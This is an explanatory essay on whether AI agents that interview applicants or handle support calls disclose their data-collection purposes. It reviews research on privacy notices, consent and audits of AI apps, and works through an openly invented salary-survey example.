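A stated purpose can affect people's answers only if they notice it. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy when they could, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. Most people who sign up for a real service probably read no more carefully.

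People remember short, prominent notices much better. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8% of the people who saw the AI label remembered it. But 29.5% of those who saw no label said they remembered one, so some of the correct answers may have been guesses. Remembering a label is also easier than understanding what a company will do with a recording.

The timing of a notice also affects what people reveal. In 2013, Idris Adjerid and colleagues asked students to answer personal questions for a university network, telling some that only students would see their answers and others that faculty would see them too. Students revealed less when told that faculty would see their answers, but a 15-second delay between the notice and the questions weakened this effect. Fifteen seconds is roughly two questions on a phone call, so an agent that mentions the pay survey in its greeting and asks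 about salary ten minutes later may have given a notice that no longer influences the answer.

Explaining a notice in conversation may help people understand it. *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) cites earlier research on informed consent in which conversational interfaces improved comprehension. The advantage may depend on who writes the explanation, since a company that profits when people agree has less reason to explain the drawbacks well.

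Li and colleagues studied what people do after an interview, when they can see everything they said. A chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, which some had kept secret. One group could then edit the transcript freely. Another had an AI tool that highlighted identifying details and offered to replace them with vaguer wording. A control group couldn't edit anything.

The AI tool reduced identifying details by 41%, with no significant loss in the quality of the answers. People who edited without help increased them by 2.6% overall, because some added new information. Those who had revealed the most identifying details removed the smallest proportion of them, even with the tool's help. Dale could similarly let Ana edit her transcript before the recruiter reads it, although an applicant might worry about what her deletions suggest.

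The researchers also asked both editing groups for permission to keep the original transcripts for research, and promised full payment to anyone who refused. Once the researchers had explained why they wanted the originals, everyone agreed, even those who had just removed details from their transcripts. The participants were dealing with a university that had promised confidentiality, so a company that sells data might get a different answer.

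### What AI apps collect and what their policies say

Even a careful reader can't learn about a purpose that a privacy policy leaves out. In 2024, Evin Jaff and colleagues examined the custom versions of ChatGPT in OpenAI's app store, many of which send information to outside services. They compared the data those services asked for with the services' privacy policies. The policies omitted most types of data collected, and only 5.8% of the services clearly disclosed what they collected. Some services requested passwords, which OpenAI prohibited.

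In an earlier audit of Amazon's Echo smart speakers, Umar Iqbal and colleagues created artificial users with different interests and tracked the advertisements they later received. Amazon used people's interactions with the speakers to infer their interests and target advertising, and some advertisers bid up to 30 times as much to reach these users. The researchers found that Amazon's policies and those of outside apps on the speakers did not always disclose such practices clearly.

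Neither audit covered recruiters or support lines, and companies may have changed their policies since. A similar audit of Ana's interview would be harder. Researchers can create an artificial Echo user and watch which advertisements arrive, but an applicant would see no sign that a salary figure had been sold. An outsider would need access to the employer's records or its contract with the buyers. When purposes are this hard to observe, we can learn little from people's behaviour about whether they accept them.

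### Fewer answers or less reliable ones

Whether the deployer loses useful information by stating a purpose depends on the purpose. Dale's pay survey would almost certainly get fewer answers if the agent explained it. But an applicant who thinks the salary question will influence her job offer has a reason to exaggerate. She no longer has that reason if the agent tells her that the answer is for a survey and that the recruiter won't see it.

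Suppose 900 applicants answer without knowing about the survey, and one in five adds £3,000 to their old salary. The survey's average will be £600 too high, and collecting more answers in the same way won't correct it. Now suppose only 400 answer after an honest explanation, and all tell the truth. If salaries typically vary by about £4,000 around the average, the standard error (the typical random error in the survey's average) rises from £133 to £200. Dale still gets a better estimate from fewer than half as many answers, because the £600 error is gone.

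These numbers are invented. In a real survey, refusals could also introduce error. If well-paid applicants were more likely to keep their salaries private, the honest survey's average would be too low. Dale could check for this by comparing the answers with published wages for similar jobs. It would have more trouble finding exaggerated salaries, because they look just like true ones.

False answers hardly matter for Acme's speech software, since a made-up address is as good as a real one for learning to recognise speech. If Acme asks permission, the main thing it loses is the recordings of people who refuse. It could pay volunteers to replace them, so asking would mostly cost it money.

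Customers may be harder to persuade when they know a support agent is trying to sell them something, so companies that use support calls to sell have the most to lose from openness. That loss is a poor argument for secrecy, because the influence depended on customers not knowing the agent's purpose.

Lost trust is harder to measure and may hurt other companies. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of recorded AI interviews, found that applicants often knew little about how employers assessed them. One participant dismissed an interview as "Probably free data for their AI, not a real interview." Another cited the allegations against CVS and HireVue and concluded that "it is no wonder nobody trusts AI interviewer agents anymore."

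That participant may never have applied to CVS, and applicants could be just as suspicious of Dale on its first call, even if it has never hidden anything. A clear opening may reassure some of them, but others will have heard similar reassurances from companies before and may not believe Dale's.
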